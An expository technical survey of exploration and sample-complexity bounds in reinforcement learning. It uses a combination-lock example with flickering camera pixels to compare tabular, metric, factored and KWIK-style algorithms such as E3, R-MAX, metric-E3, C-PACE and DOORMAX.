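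S appears to the first power in every row, and algorithms now exist that match the episodic rows up to logarithms. For transitions that change by step, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a modified version of an optimistic algorithm called MVP needs SAH³/ε² episodes at every accuracy ε. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only after a long burn-in, which was S³AH³ episodes for the first of them, from 2017. For fixed transitions, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of order H√(SAK) on the regret over K episodes, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. Dividing by K and setting the result equal to ε gives SAH²/ε² episodes.

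Zhang and colleagues also point out that no method could improve on their number of samples even with a simulator, which lets the learner pick any state and action and draw an outcome on demand. The factor S therefore remains even when the learner doesn't have to find its way to each state. The lower bound of Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because it applies to single-step episodes, where no action has later consequences.

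These are worst-case bounds, and an algorithm designed for a smaller family of environments may need far fewer samples in a particular member of that family. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) treats SAH³/ε² as the baseline. For environments with additional structure, other measures of complexity replace the factor SA. E3, R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning assume no such structure, so their guarantees must also cover the slot machines.

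### A camera on the lock

Suppose the agent in the lock receives a picture instead of the number of its state. One part of the picture shows the current step and whether the agent is alive. The rest is 20 black-or-white pixels that flicker at random, regardless of the state. Each of the 40 states can now appear as 2^20 (about a million) different pictures, so there are about 42 million distinct observations and 168 million observation-action pairs. The same twenty actions still open the lock, and a person who ignored the flicker would need no more attempts than before.

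The tabular agent needs more episodes here than in the plain lock, where R-MAX finished within about 160. An episode can try at most 20 new pairs, so trying each pair once takes at least 8.4 million episodes. That is still far fewer than the trillion that random play needs. With 40 flickering pixels, however, trying every pair once takes at least 8.8 × 10^12 episodes, eight times the average wait under random play. Cameras have many more pixels. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, a common input size for agents that play video games, has 7,056 pixels with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^16,992 different images.

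E3 counts a state as known only after many visits, and with 20 flickering pixels the same picture rarely comes back. Any particular picture of the first lock state appears about once in a million episodes, and the agent plays some 1,300 episodes before it is likely to see any starting picture a second time. Even if five trials of each of the four actions were enough to make a picture known, a given starting picture would need 20 visits, which takes about 20 million episodes. The threshold in E3's proof rises from about 4 × 10^15 visits in the plain lock to about 5 × 10^39 with the flickering pixels. E3 plans only when it reaches a known state, so in practice it would never plan. In every new picture, all four actions are equally untried, so balanced wandering picks one arbitrarily.

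**The transition model.** In the plain lock, the agent may find the right action at step 1 in one episode and the right action at step 2 in another. The planner can join the two because both episodes passed through the same state. With the camera, each episode produces a chain of 20 pictures that almost never shares a picture with any other chain, so the planner cannot join them, and the next episode begins with a picture that is in none of them. Zhang and colleagues show that an agent can plan well with a transition table that is mostly blank. But their algorithm gets on average about H³/ε² trials of each state-action pair at each step, and the camera agent has not tried most pairs at all.

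Relying on a single trial per action made the plain lock easy, but the flicker rules that out too. With the camera, an action taken in one picture can lead to any of about a million next pictures, so an agent that relied on a single trial would plan a route through one particular next picture and almost never reach it.

Optimism guides R-MAX only because the agent eventually runs out of untried actions. In the plain lock, the dead branch has about 80 state-action pairs, and after trying them the agent has no reason to go back. With the camera, the dead branch has about 80 million pairs, and each looks as good as a live one until the agent has tried it. With random 84 × 84 images, every frame would be new and equally promising for as long as the agent ran. Practical agents that earn a bonus for novelty have a related problem, known as the noisy-television problem.

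If no state-action pair reaches m visits, Delayed Q-learning never updates its table, and every Q-value stays at its initial maximum. All actions then remain tied in every image, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If it always picks the action listed first, it repeats the same twenty actions in every episode.

The camera images prevent exploitation as well as exploration. Even if the agent happens to open the lock, its table connects the reward with twenty particular images. The next episode starts with a different image, for which the table has no entry, so the earlier success is of little use.

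A planner could compute a value for each of 42 million observations, and the 168 million Q-values would fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The full transition table of R-MAX would have about 7 × 10^15 entries, and for 84 × 84 images both tables would be too large to store. An implementation can plan over only the images the agent has seen, but the plan then doesn't specify an action for a new image.

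A tabular method treats each picture only as a label, so two pictures that differ in one flickering pixel are as distinct to it as two with nothing in common. It has to allow for the possibility that each of the 42 million pictures is a separate bandit problem, and in that case the lower bounds apply in full. At ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is about 17 billion episodes, ignoring constants. For tasks without episodes, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that every algorithm has some environment in which it loses on average at least a quarter of a unit of reward per step throughout the first DSA/32 steps. D is the diameter, the average time the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. With 42 million states, 4 actions and D = 40, DSA/32 is about 210 million steps.

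### Too many observations, or too little information

Kearns and Singh stated these limits as two caveats when they presented E3. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe the state of the environment, which they said "may be an impractical assumption for some reinforcement learning problems". It also does not cover state spaces so large that the agent would need function approximation, meaning a predictor that generalises from some states to others. For both cases, the results available at the time were asymptotic, so they described what happens after unlimited experience and gave no number of steps. Kearns and Singh left both extensions to future work.

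The two caveats concern different problems, which people often confuse because cameras tend to cause both at once. The flickering lock has too many observations, but each picture shows the step and whether the agent is alive, which is all the agent needs to know. An environment is called partially observable when the observation does not determine the state.

If a blank screen replaces the flickering picture, the environment still has 40 states, but the agent has only one observation. A tabular method that treats the observation as the state sees one state with four actions. R-MAX would try each action m times, receive no reward, and estimate that every action has zero value. It would stop exploring after a few episodes with a wrong model that it treats as accurate, whereas in the flickering lock it explores almost endlessly.

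The agent can get around the blank screen by remembering what it has done, because its complete history of observations and actions is a state in the Markov sense. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. By step 20, the agent may have taken any of 4^19 sequences of actions, about 270 billion. Treating histories as states therefore turns partial observability into a problem of too many observations, which is probably one reason the two are easily confused.

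The two locks differ in how much a better algorithm could help. In the blank lock, the agent learns from a failed episode only that one sequence of twenty actions is wrong. Any algorithm therefore has to try sequences one by one, and on average it needs about 550 billion episodes, half of the 4^20 possible sequences. No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in episodes, even though the environment has only 40 states. In the flickering lock, every observation contains the information the agent needs. A learner that worked out which pixels matter could open this lock about as quickly as R-MAX opens the plain one.

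Real tasks often combine a large observation space with partial observability. A single photograph of a ball in flight does not show which way the ball is moving. An agent that receives the last four frames can work out the direction, but there are about 10^67,970 possible combinations of four 84 × 84 pixel frames. Much of the theory of exploration from images sets partial observability aside. It assumes that a small number of latent states, which the agent never sees directly, generate the observations, and that each observation could have come from only one of them.

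### Real frames are far fewer than possible frames

The figure of 10^16,992 exaggerates the difficulty. Almost all of those images are grey static that would never appear in a camera recording or a game. The agent doesn't have to learn about states it can never reach, and a program can store just the images that have occurred. If a display showed the plain lock with no flicker, there would be 40 images, and R-MAX would open the lock from the images as easily as from the state numbers. Images are hard for these methods because they vary in ways that have nothing to do with the task.

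This works for environments that produce few distinct frames, but the designer still has to choose a value for S, the number of states. In the analysis by Strehl and colleagues, R-MAX takes S as an input, and the number of times it must try a state-action pair before treating it as known depends on S. To keep the guarantee, the designer needs an upper bound on the number of frames that can actually occur, and usually nobody knows a useful one. The number of possible images is a safe bound, but it makes the required number of trials impractically large.

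In most environments, even the number of real frames is enormous, because each detail that varies independently multiplies it. For example, if a game screen shows a player and three opponents, each at any of 100 positions, and a score with 1,000 possible values, there are 100⁴ · 1,000 = 10^11 different screens, out of the 10^16,992 images that the pixels could form. An agent that took a thousand steps per second and never saw the same screen twice would need more than three years to see them all. At that speed, trying each of four actions five times on every screen would take over sixty years.

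Physical cameras make the problem worse because their sensors are noisy. If every pixel of an 84 × 84 image varied between two neighbouring shades of grey, a motionless scene could still produce 2^7,056 different images, or about 10^2,124. Storing only the images that occur does not help, because each image occurs once.

In the game, the score multiplies the number of possible screens by a thousand, though it usually has no bearing on where the player should move. If a designer cropped it out of the picture, 10^8 screens would remain, which the agent could see in a little over a day. But the designer has to know that the score does not matter. The tabular method cannot learn this, because it never compares one screen with another.

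## Can a measure of distance between states replace the count of states?

*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) introduces metric-E3, an algorithm that uses a distance between state-action pairs to learn about one pair from experience with nearby pairs. The amount of experience it needs depends on the number of neighbourhoods in the environment instead of the number of states.

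### Metric-E3

The distance must be symmetric, and every pair must be at distance 0 from itself. The triangle inequality need not hold, so a pair can be close to two others that are far from each other. The proof depends on two assumptions about procedures that the designer supplies.

- **Local modelling.** Given m recorded transitions from pairs within distance α of (s, a), a procedure called Model draws a next state and a reward for (s, a) itself. The errors in its next-state probabilities, added up over all next states, come to at most α, and its reward is off by at most α. Only the starting points have to be close together. The next states may be anywhere.
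- **Approximate planning.** Given a simulator of an MDP, a procedure called Plan returns a policy within β of the best H-step policy.

The second assumption, that a suitable planner is available, leaves out much of the computational difficulty, because a distance doesn't make the state space any smaller. Kakade and colleagues say they set planning aside to measure the difficulty of exploration alone. Sparse sampling is one planner that qualifies, and its running time does not depend on S but grows exponentially with H.

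In E3 a state becomes known after many visits. In metric-E3 a state-action pair is known once the agent has m experiences within distance α of it, even if the agent has never tried that pair. The agent stores all its experience and checks whether a pair is known whenever planning requires it, instead of keeping a list of known pairs. As in E3, the agent then explores if the escape plan's value in the model exceeds a threshold, here ε. Otherwise it halts and outputs the exploitation plan.

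To count neighbourhoods, call a set of pairs a cover at radius α if every pair lies within α of some member. A cover is minimal if removing any member would leave some pair uncovered. The covering number N(α) is the size of the largest minimal cover, and it replaces S in the pigeonhole argument. When m = 1, a pair is unknown only if it is more than α away from every pair the agent has tried. The unknown pairs the agent meets are therefore all more than α apart, so there are at most N(α) of them. For larger m there are at most m·N(α).

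Kakade and colleagues measure value as average reward per step, between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, metric-E3 halts after at most

H·m·N(α) / (ε − α(H + 1)) · ln(1/δ) + m·N(α) actions,

and its policy is within ε + 2β + 2α(H + 1) of optimal from the state where it halts. The last term counts the actions in unknown territory. The first counts the escape attempts, each of which takes H steps and succeeds with probability at least ε − α(H + 1). Neither S nor A appears. The formula does require ε to exceed α(H + 1), so with H = 20 and ε = 0.1, α must be below 0.0048. Since α is both the radius of a neighbourhood and the permitted error of its model, long horizons require small neighbourhoods and very accurate models.

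### Where the number of states went

E3's simulation lemma contained S, the number of states, so Kakade and colleagues proved one that did not. If the errors in a model's next-state probabilities add up to at most α for every state-action pair, and its rewards are within α of the true rewards, then every policy's H-step value in the model is within α(H + 1) of its true value. The proof compares the probabilities of all paths in the model with those in the environment. Each step adds at most α to the total difference, so after H steps it is at most αH, and the reward error adds another α. The R-MAX version allowed an error of α for each of the S next states separately, so its bound contained α·S per step.

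The new lemma is cleaner, but it moves part of the dependence on S into the local modelling assumption. An agent that estimates next-state probabilities by counting still needs trials in proportion to the number of possible next states. In the flickering lock, each action can lead to about a million pictures. At α = 0.0048, counting would take roughly 46 billion trials per neighbourhood, and this would be the value of m in the bound. m can be small only if Model contains prior knowledge, for instance that the pixels flicker independently of everything else.

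The summed error is also a harsh measure in continuous spaces. If a robot's next position is certain and Model predicts a point one millimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap, and the error is as large as if Model had predicted a point in another building. In *PAC Optimal Exploration in Continuous Space Markov Decision Processes*, Pazis and Parr (2013) called the assumptions of the 2003 work overly optimistic, because Model has to be accurate everywhere with certainty and not just with high probability. They also noted that the 2003 work gave no concrete algorithm.

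### A maze with a vision sensor

Kakade and colleagues' main example is a sighted agent in a maze, where the distance between two positions is 0 if there is a clear line of sight between them and infinity otherwise. This distance violates the triangle inequality, because someone in a doorway can see into two rooms whose occupants cannot see each other. The agent needs only one experience per neighbourhood (m = 1) because it is assumed to know in advance roughly what its movements do. A person entering a room can likewise tell which way leads through the door and which into the wall, but not what lies in the rooms beyond.

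At any radius, N(α) is then the largest number of positions that can be chosen so that none is visible from another. For a maze where this number is 30, with H = 50, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and perfect local models, the bound is about 45,000 actions, whether the maze has a thousand positions or a continuum of them. E3's bound for a continuum is infinite. Exploration can also go faster than planned, because the corridor beyond a corner comes into view as the agent approaches, and positions there become known before it arrives.

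Predictions get worse with distance even when nothing blocks the view, so Kakade and colleagues also consider adding a multiple of the ordinary distance to the line-of-sight distance. Covering a long corridor then takes several neighbourhoods.

To evaluate this distance, the agent needs to know where it is, where it was at every earlier step, and whether a wall stands between the two. It needs the same information for every position the planner simulates. The example therefore gives the agent positions and walls instead of images. An agent with only camera images would have to decide whether two images show places in view of each other, and nothing in metric-E3 helps it do this. Comparing each experience with all earlier ones also takes time, with about a billion evaluations for 45,000 actions.

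### Why not just divide the floor into regions?

A simpler idea is to cut the floor into regions and run E3 with each region as one state. Kakade and colleagues explain why this often fails. On a plane there are corners where three or more regions meet. Suppose an agent in region C1 walks toward the corner it shares with C2 and C3. If it started slightly to the left, it ends up in C2, and if slightly to the right, in C3. The current region alone does not determine the odds of reaching each next region, so the Markov property is lost. An agent that usually entered C1 from the left might estimate that walking ahead leads to C2 nine times in ten. It might then use that estimate to plan a route that enters C1 from the right, and nearly always end up in C3.

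Metric-E3 avoids this because it never merges states. It pools experience to predict what an action does, but applies the prediction to the exact position. The drawback is that the planner must also handle exact positions.

Aggregation can still work in smoother environments. If movement is noisy enough, two nearby starting points are almost equally likely to land in C2, and small regions keep the remaining error small. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) describes one such method, by Ortner and Ryabko (2012), which assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. Its regret over K episodes grows like K^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), where d is the dimension of the state space. For d = 2 that is K^(5/6), so the average loss per episode shrinks like K^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

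### Fitted R-MAX

Jong and Stone (2007), in *Model-Based Exploration in Continuous State Spaces*, implemented similar ideas in Fitted R-MAX, which assumes that states are points in a bounded region of Euclidean space and that an action has similar effects in nearby states. To predict what action a does in state s, it weights every earlier trial of a by e^(−(distance/b)²), where b sets how far experience generalises. It then applies the change from each trial, such as "0.05 to the right", to s, rather than predicting that the agent will land where it landed before.

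Fitted R-MAX, like R-MAX, treats a state-action pair as known after m trials, but it counts nearby trials as fractions of a trial. With m = 1, the pair (s, a) becomes known after one trial of a at s, or after three trials of a at distance b from s, each counted as 0.37 of a trial. The planner computes values only at the points of a fixed grid and interpolates between them.

Jong and Stone tested Fitted R-MAX on two standard problems with two state variables each. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. In Puddle World, an agent with slightly noisy steps crosses a square to a goal in the corner while avoiding two puddles. Fitted R-MAX did better on both problems than three of the strongest entries from a 2005 benchmarking workshop. One of those entries used the same kind of directed exploration on a fixed division of the state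 space, which suggests that Fitted R-MAX benefited from generalisation as well as exploration.

A second experiment, with 50 runs on Mountain Car, tested the effect of the generalisation method alone. A version that predicted the landing point from earlier trials, instead of the change in state, also learned quickly but settled on worse policies. In one run it chose reverse in a large region where the car was already moving forward, because nearby trials happened to end in better places. Narrowing b improved the final policies but slowed learning. Ordinary R-MAX on a 100 × 100 division was much slower than either version. Jong and Stone concluded that the real trade-off in continuous problems is between exploration and generalisation. They also acknowledged that generalising this way forfeits R-MAX's guarantee.

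In Mountain Car, the effect of pressing the accelerator changes smoothly with position and speed, but the optimal value jumps at the boundary between states where the car has enough energy to get out of the valley and states where it must first reverse. Nobody can locate that boundary without already knowing a good policy.

### C-PACE and its successors

Pazis and Parr put the smoothness exactly there, in the values. Their algorithm, C-PACE, assumes that the Q-values of two pairs differ by at most L times the distance between them, where L is the Lipschitz constant. It estimates the value of a pair from its k nearest neighbours among past trials. Each neighbour contributes

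reward + γ · (estimated value of the next state) + L · (distance to the neighbour),

capped at the largest possible value, and the estimate is the average of the k contributions. The term L · distance is the optimism: it is the most by which the pair could be better than its neighbour. If there are too few neighbours in range, the largest possible value stands in for each missing one. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and it stores a trial only if the pair was not yet known.

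Like Delayed Q-learning, C-PACE estimates averages and no transition probabilities, so the number of possible next states does not enter. Pazis and Parr bound the number of steps that are not near-optimal. If rewards are at most 1 and each source of error gets a fixed share of ε, their bound works out at

N / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) steps, up to logarithms,

which is R-MAX's bound with the covering number N of the state-action space in place of S²A. The radius hides a further cost. Neighbours have to be close enough for L · distance to be small compared with ε(1 − γ), so a large L or a long horizon means many more neighbourhoods. In Mountain Car, the jump in value would call for an enormous L.

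The test problem was a simulation of HIV treatment whose six state variables are the concentrations of healthy and infected cells of two types, free virus, and the immune cells that attack the virus. Every five simulated days, the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. It is rewarded for a high count of the immune cells and penalized for virus and the drugs' side effects. Every episode starts in a stable unhealthy state, and an agent that acts at random never gets far from it. Several tabular PAC algorithms, run on a discretized state space, made no meaningful progress in days of computation. C-PACE found a good policy in fewer than 500 episodes, cycling the drugs to bring the patient to a healthy equilibrium that needs no more medication.

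This result depends partly on choices made by hand. Pazis and Parr set L by cross-validation, though they report that performance remained good over several orders of magnitude of L. They used k = 1, which suits a simulation without randomness. Since each episode represents about two years, treating patients one after another would have taken centuries.

Pazis and Parr's next algorithm, in *Efficient PAC-Optimal Exploration in Concurrent, Continuous State MDPs with Delayed Updates* (2016), addressed that last problem. It lets the agent explore several environments at once and keep acting while it is still updating its values, and its bounds are better than those of earlier work even for a single environment. The paper also replaces Kakade's count of mistakes with the total cost of exploration, which adds up how far the loss at each bad step exceeds ε.

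Pazis, Parr and How, in *Improving PAC Exploration Using the Median of Means*, then reduced the number of samples needed per state-action pair by splitting the samples into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. The number needed now depends on how much the value of an action's outcomes varies, rather than on the square of the largest possible value. They nonetheless open the paper by saying that even the best published bounds are too pessimistic for practical use.

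### How much smoothness can buy

*Projection by Convolution* (2024) proves that every algorithm for environments with Lipschitz rewards and transitions needs on the order of C^(dH) · ε^(−d−2) samples in the worst case, where d is the dimension of the state-action space and C is a constant above 1. With ε = 0.1, the second factor alone is 10^4 for two dimensions, 10^8 for six, and 10^7,058 for one dimension per pixel of an 84 × 84 image.

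The first factor comes from compounding. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (2024) constructs an environment where each step can multiply the gap between two states by a constant, so a tiny initial gap leads to a large difference in the final reward. If the gap doubles at every step, the value after 20 steps can change 2^18, or about 262,000, times as fast as the dynamics of any single step. Values can therefore change sharply over a long horizon even when the dynamics are smooth, as they do at the cliff in Mountain Car. Environments whose rewards and transitions have well-behaved higher-order derivatives require fewer samples, but the exponent still grows with d.

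### Distances between images, sounds and texts

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) says, without giving an argument, that metric-E3, Fitted R-MAX and the algorithms of Pazis and Parr "fail to be a good fit" for agents that perceive through images, text or audio. The theorems for these algorithms do not exclude images, because they allow any distance that meets their assumptions, so the claim depends on whether someone can supply such a distance for images.

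The obvious distance measure counts the pixels that differ between two images. In the flickering lock, suppose one pixel shows whether the agent is alive and 20 others flicker. Two pictures of the same state then differ in ten pixels on average, while a live picture and a dead one from the same step differ in eleven. A random live picture is closer to another live picture than to a dead one only 56 per cent of the time. Grouping pictures that lie within a fixed radius of each other doesn't help either. With a radius below one pixel, every picture is its own neighbourhood, and the agent again faces 42 million distinct observations. With a radius of one pixel or more, neighbourhoods contain both live and dead pictures.

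An 84 × 84 image with brightness between 0 and 1 might show a key that occupies 3 × 3 pixels and opens the only door. If picking up the key turns those nine pixels from white to black, the Euclidean distance between the images before and after is 3. Dimming the whole picture by 5 per cent of the brightness range gives a distance of 4.2, so the agent would treat a passing cloud as more important than the key. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel ranks these two changes correctly. It also lets the agent ignore faint sensor noise, which a tabular method cannot do. But if the camera turns by the width of one pixel, some pixel on a sharp edge goes from black to white, and two views of the same place are then the maximum distance apart.

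Sound and text have the same problem. A 440-hertz tone that starts 1.1 milliseconds later has almost exactly the opposite waveform, though nobody could hear the difference. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning while changing the text by only one word.

Even if nearby images always behaved alike, there would be too many neighbourhoods. If the distance between two images is their largest pixel difference, a neighbourhood of radius 1/4 covers half of each pixel's brightness range, so covering all images with d pixels takes about 2^d neighbourhoods. That is 64 for six variables and about 10^2,124 for 84 × 84 pixels, at a resolution that barely separates light from dark. Fitted R-MAX would fail with fewer variables than that, because its planner used a grid of 64 points per variable, which comes to 69 billion points for the six variables of the HIV problem. Its way of generalising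 also requires adding the difference between two successive images to a third image, which would usually produce a picture that no camera could take.

### Low-dimensional surfaces

The count of 2^d includes all the static that no camera records, but metric methods need to cover only the images that occur. If a robot moves through an unchanging room, its position and heading determine what its camera sees, so all its images lie on a three-dimensional surface, however many pixels they have. At 20 values per dimension, that surface has 8,000 neighbourhoods. C-PACE's covering number counts only the state-action pairs that the agent can reach, so the bound shrinks without anyone having to describe the surface to the algorithm.

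*Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that, for a method that trains neural networks, the exponent in the sample complexity grows with the dimension of the surface on which the states lie, not with the dimension of the space around it. The bound also contains a factor that can be infinite if one of the assumptions fails. In analyses of this family of methods, such a factor usually measures how badly the agent's data cover the states that a good policy would visit. If it does so here, the theorem assumes that exploration has already succeeded. For methods that do explore, *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) reports that regret in episodic Lipschitz problems grows like K^(1 − 1/d′) over K episodes, where d′ is an "effective dimension" that depends on both the environment and the algorithm.

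The reply works for a still room. Three other people walking about add six dimensions, and with ten values for each of the resulting nine dimensions, there are a billion neighbourhoods. The surface can also curve so sharply that a small movement changes most pixels, which again makes L large. A low dimension does not help with the key either, because the images with and without it remain close together.

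### Learning the distance

The remaining option is to learn a distance that ignores clouds and registers keys. Theorists have a precise notion of what such a distance should be. A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

d(s, s′) = the largest value over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|s′, a)) ].

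W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, over which one must move probability to turn the first next-state distribution into the second. This defines d in terms of itself, as the Bellman equation does for values, and a solution exists for the same reason. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, so the optimal values have the smoothness that C-PACE needs in its own values, with L = 1.

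This gives the right answer for the flickering lock. Two pictures of the same state are at distance 0, whatever the flicker. A live and a dead picture at step 20 are at distance 1, because the right action earns 1 in the live state and 0 in the dead one. At γ = 0.95, the distance between live and dead at step 1 is 0.95^19, about 0.38. At a small radius, the million pictures of each state merge, leaving at most the lock's 160 state-action pairs to explore.

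Computing this distance requires the rewards and transitions of the whole lock. An agent that has never opened the lock has seen only rewards of 0, and from those data the equation gives a distance of 0 between all pictures, live or dead. If the agent then uses this distance to decide which pictures are known, every picture becomes known after m trials of each action, every plan is worth 0, and the agent stops exploring. It is in the same position as the agent with the blank screen, even though its camera shows everything it needs.

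Pazis and Parr thought it reasonable to expect that a suitable distance exists, and left finding it automatically to future work. Some later methods assume only that the optimal Q-values are smooth with respect to the distance. The absolute difference between the optimal Q-values of two state-action pairs always satisfies this assumption, and if those values lie between 0 and 1, two neighbourhoods of radius 1/4 cover any environment. But computing this distance from its definition requires the optimal Q-values, which already determine the best actions.

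A distance learned from the first five steps of a lock may carry over to the sixth if the same visual features still distinguish live states from dead ones. If every step looks different, the agent needs observations from step 6 to learn which differences matter there, but it needs a good distance to reach step 6 reliably. Algorithms that learn decoders, functions that map each observation to a hidden state, resolve this circular dependency by working outward one step at a time.

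## Do known state variables or a learner that reports its own ignorance help?

A designer who cannot supply a useful distance may still know which variables make up the state. A robot's state might consist of its position, its speed, what it is carrying and how much paper is left in the printer. Each variable multiplies the number of states, but the rules for how the state changes may still be short because, for example, the robot's next position does not depend on the paper supply. An MDP described this way is called factored. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) extended E3 to factored MDPs.

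### One small table per variable

In a factored MDP the state is a list of n variables. Under each action, the next value of a variable depends only on the current values of a few variables, called its parents, and the variables draw their next values independently of one another. The probability of a transition is therefore a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | parents of variable 1, a) · … · Pₙ(s′ₙ | parents of variable n, a).

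The reward also splits into parts that each depend on a few variables.

An environment with 4 actions and 20 binary variables, each with two parents, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, and its full transition table has about 4.4 × 10^12 entries. The factored description needs only 20 · 4 · 4 = 320 probabilities, because each variable needs one for each of its parents' four possible settings under each action. Each step samples 20 of these probabilities, one per variable, so 16 well-chosen steps could try all of them once, while trying every state-action pair once takes 4.2 million steps. With 100 variables, there would be about 10^30 states but only 1,600 probabilities.

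Factored E3 keeps records for each table row, which is a combination of one variable, one action and one setting of the variable's parents. A row becomes known after enough trials, and a state is known when all the rows that apply to it are known. The agent can therefore know a state it has never visited. The pigeonhole argument applies to 320 rows instead of a million states.

Kearns and Koller had to change both lemmas behind E3. The original proof of the simulation lemma set aside every walk that crosses a rare transition. If 20 variables each flip a fair coin, every transition has probability 2^-20, so that proof would set aside every walk. Kearns and Koller set aside only the walks that use a rare table entry. They also had to replace the extra state that represented unknown states, because a planner that exploits the factored description can only work with settings of the variables.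 Their model gives every variable one additional value, which the variable takes when the agent uses an unknown row and keeps from then on. Both plans treat this value as E3's plans treated the extra state.

The resulting threshold is as loose as E3's. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the accuracy required by the new simulation lemma takes about 10^25 trials per row in the example, ignoring constants. A tighter calculation bounds the total error by the sum of the errors for the 20 variables. About 3 million trials per row are enough to keep that sum within 0.05, or about a billion for all 320 rows. Reaching the same accuracy for the full table takes about 2 × 10^15 trials.

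### Planning and dependencies

Kearns and Koller assume that the agent has a planner for factored MDPs and count each call to it as one step of computation, but the planning itself can be hard. If each variable has two parents, its value depends on two variables after one step, on up to four after two steps, and possibly on all twenty after five. The value of a state five steps before a reward may then depend on every variable, and a table of such values has a million entries although the rules fit into 320 numbers. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) notes that finding the best policy can take exponential time even when the description is compact. Langford's timeline, *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, calls the planning problem "fundamentally hard". *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives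 the first polynomial-time algorithm that needs neither an assumed planner nor linear transitions, but it assumes that the value function is a weighted sum of given functions that each depend on only a few variables.

When the goal is average reward per step, the guarantee also depends on how long the best policy takes to approach its long-run average. In a factored MDP this time can be exponential in n, even when each variable has at most four parents, as in the model of magnetism that Kearns and Koller use as an example. But they prove that the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In two networks from real applications, with ten and eight variables, the largest group had three or four members.

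The designer must also state which variables are parents of which. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, removed this requirement with a method that learns the dependencies while it explores. If each variable has two parents, 20 variables give only 190 possible pairs for each, so the agent can keep a table for every pair and discard those that predict badly. With n variables, the number of candidate parent sets grows like n raised to the number of parents. Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, removed the need to know the maximum number of parents, but their guarantee is for ergodic environments, in which the agent cannot get permanently stuck. Guo and Brunskill (2017), in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs*, also let the agent learn which variables matter for the task. The amount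 of experience it needs then depends on the number of parents of those variables, even if other variables have many more.

Even a factored description can make an agent learn the same fact many times. In the Taxi problem, a taxi moves around a 5 × 5 grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. The taxi's next position depends on its current position, so the table for the action North has 25 rows, and the agent must learn the effect of a wall separately in each cell. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) describes the state as a set of objects and makes the effects of actions depend on relations between them. "North moves the taxi up by one unless it touches a wall to the north" is then a single rule for every cell, and it still holds on a larger grid.

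Their learner, DOORMAX, compares the situations in which an action had the same effect. Suppose the taxi moves one cell east from a place with walls to the north and west, then does so again from a place with a wall only to the north. The learner concludes that a wall to the west doesn't affect moving east. If seven yes-or-no conditions describe a situation and an action has one possible effect, nine such observations are enough. This count excludes attempts that had no effect. If a door opens only for one combination of ten switches, the agent may need 1,024 attempts before it has an effect to learn from.

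### Pixels are not the variables

A factored description works well in the flickering lock. One variable with 40 values gives the step and whether the agent is alive, and its only parent is itself. The 20 flickering pixels have no parents. The agent therefore needs 160 table rows for the lock and 80 for the pixels, compared with 168 million observation-action pairs. But the designer of this example has told the agent which part of the picture encodes the variable and has made the pixels independent of everything else.

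Most images lack this convenience. Suppose a one-pixel ball moves left or right with equal probability. An agent that treats each pixel as a variable learns that the pixel to the ball's left lights up half the time, and so does the pixel to its right. It then draws the two independently, so a quarter of its predictions contain two balls and another quarter contain none. Kearns and Koller exclude links between variables within the same time step, but an object creates such links among its pixels.

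The tables are also too large. If each greyscale pixel's next value depended only on itself and its eight neighbours, its table would have 256⁹, or about 5 × 10^21, rows per action. If the agent had to find those nine parents among the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image, there would be about 10^29 possible sets. When a robot walks through a door, a pixel's next value depends on which door it was, so its parents may include most of the image.

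The ball's position and speed follow simple rules, but each is a function of many pixels, and the agent does not know that function. Object-oriented methods do not provide it either. Diuk and colleagues start from attributes that the agent perceives directly, such as the taxi's coordinates. An agent can try to learn the function from data by training a decoder, but this requires more than a table of dependencies.

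### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

E3, R-MAX, metric-E3 and factored E3 each use their own rule to separate the predictions they can trust from those they cannot. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined this step as a learning problem of its own, abbreviated KWIK. The learner receives a class F of candidate functions that contains the correct one. An adversary picks the correct function and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order, so a guarantee for the learner also covers the inputs that an exploring agent's own actions produce. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". It sees the correct output, possibly with noise, only after an "I don't know". The probability that a run contains any inaccurate prediction must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound B, which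 should be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem's description.

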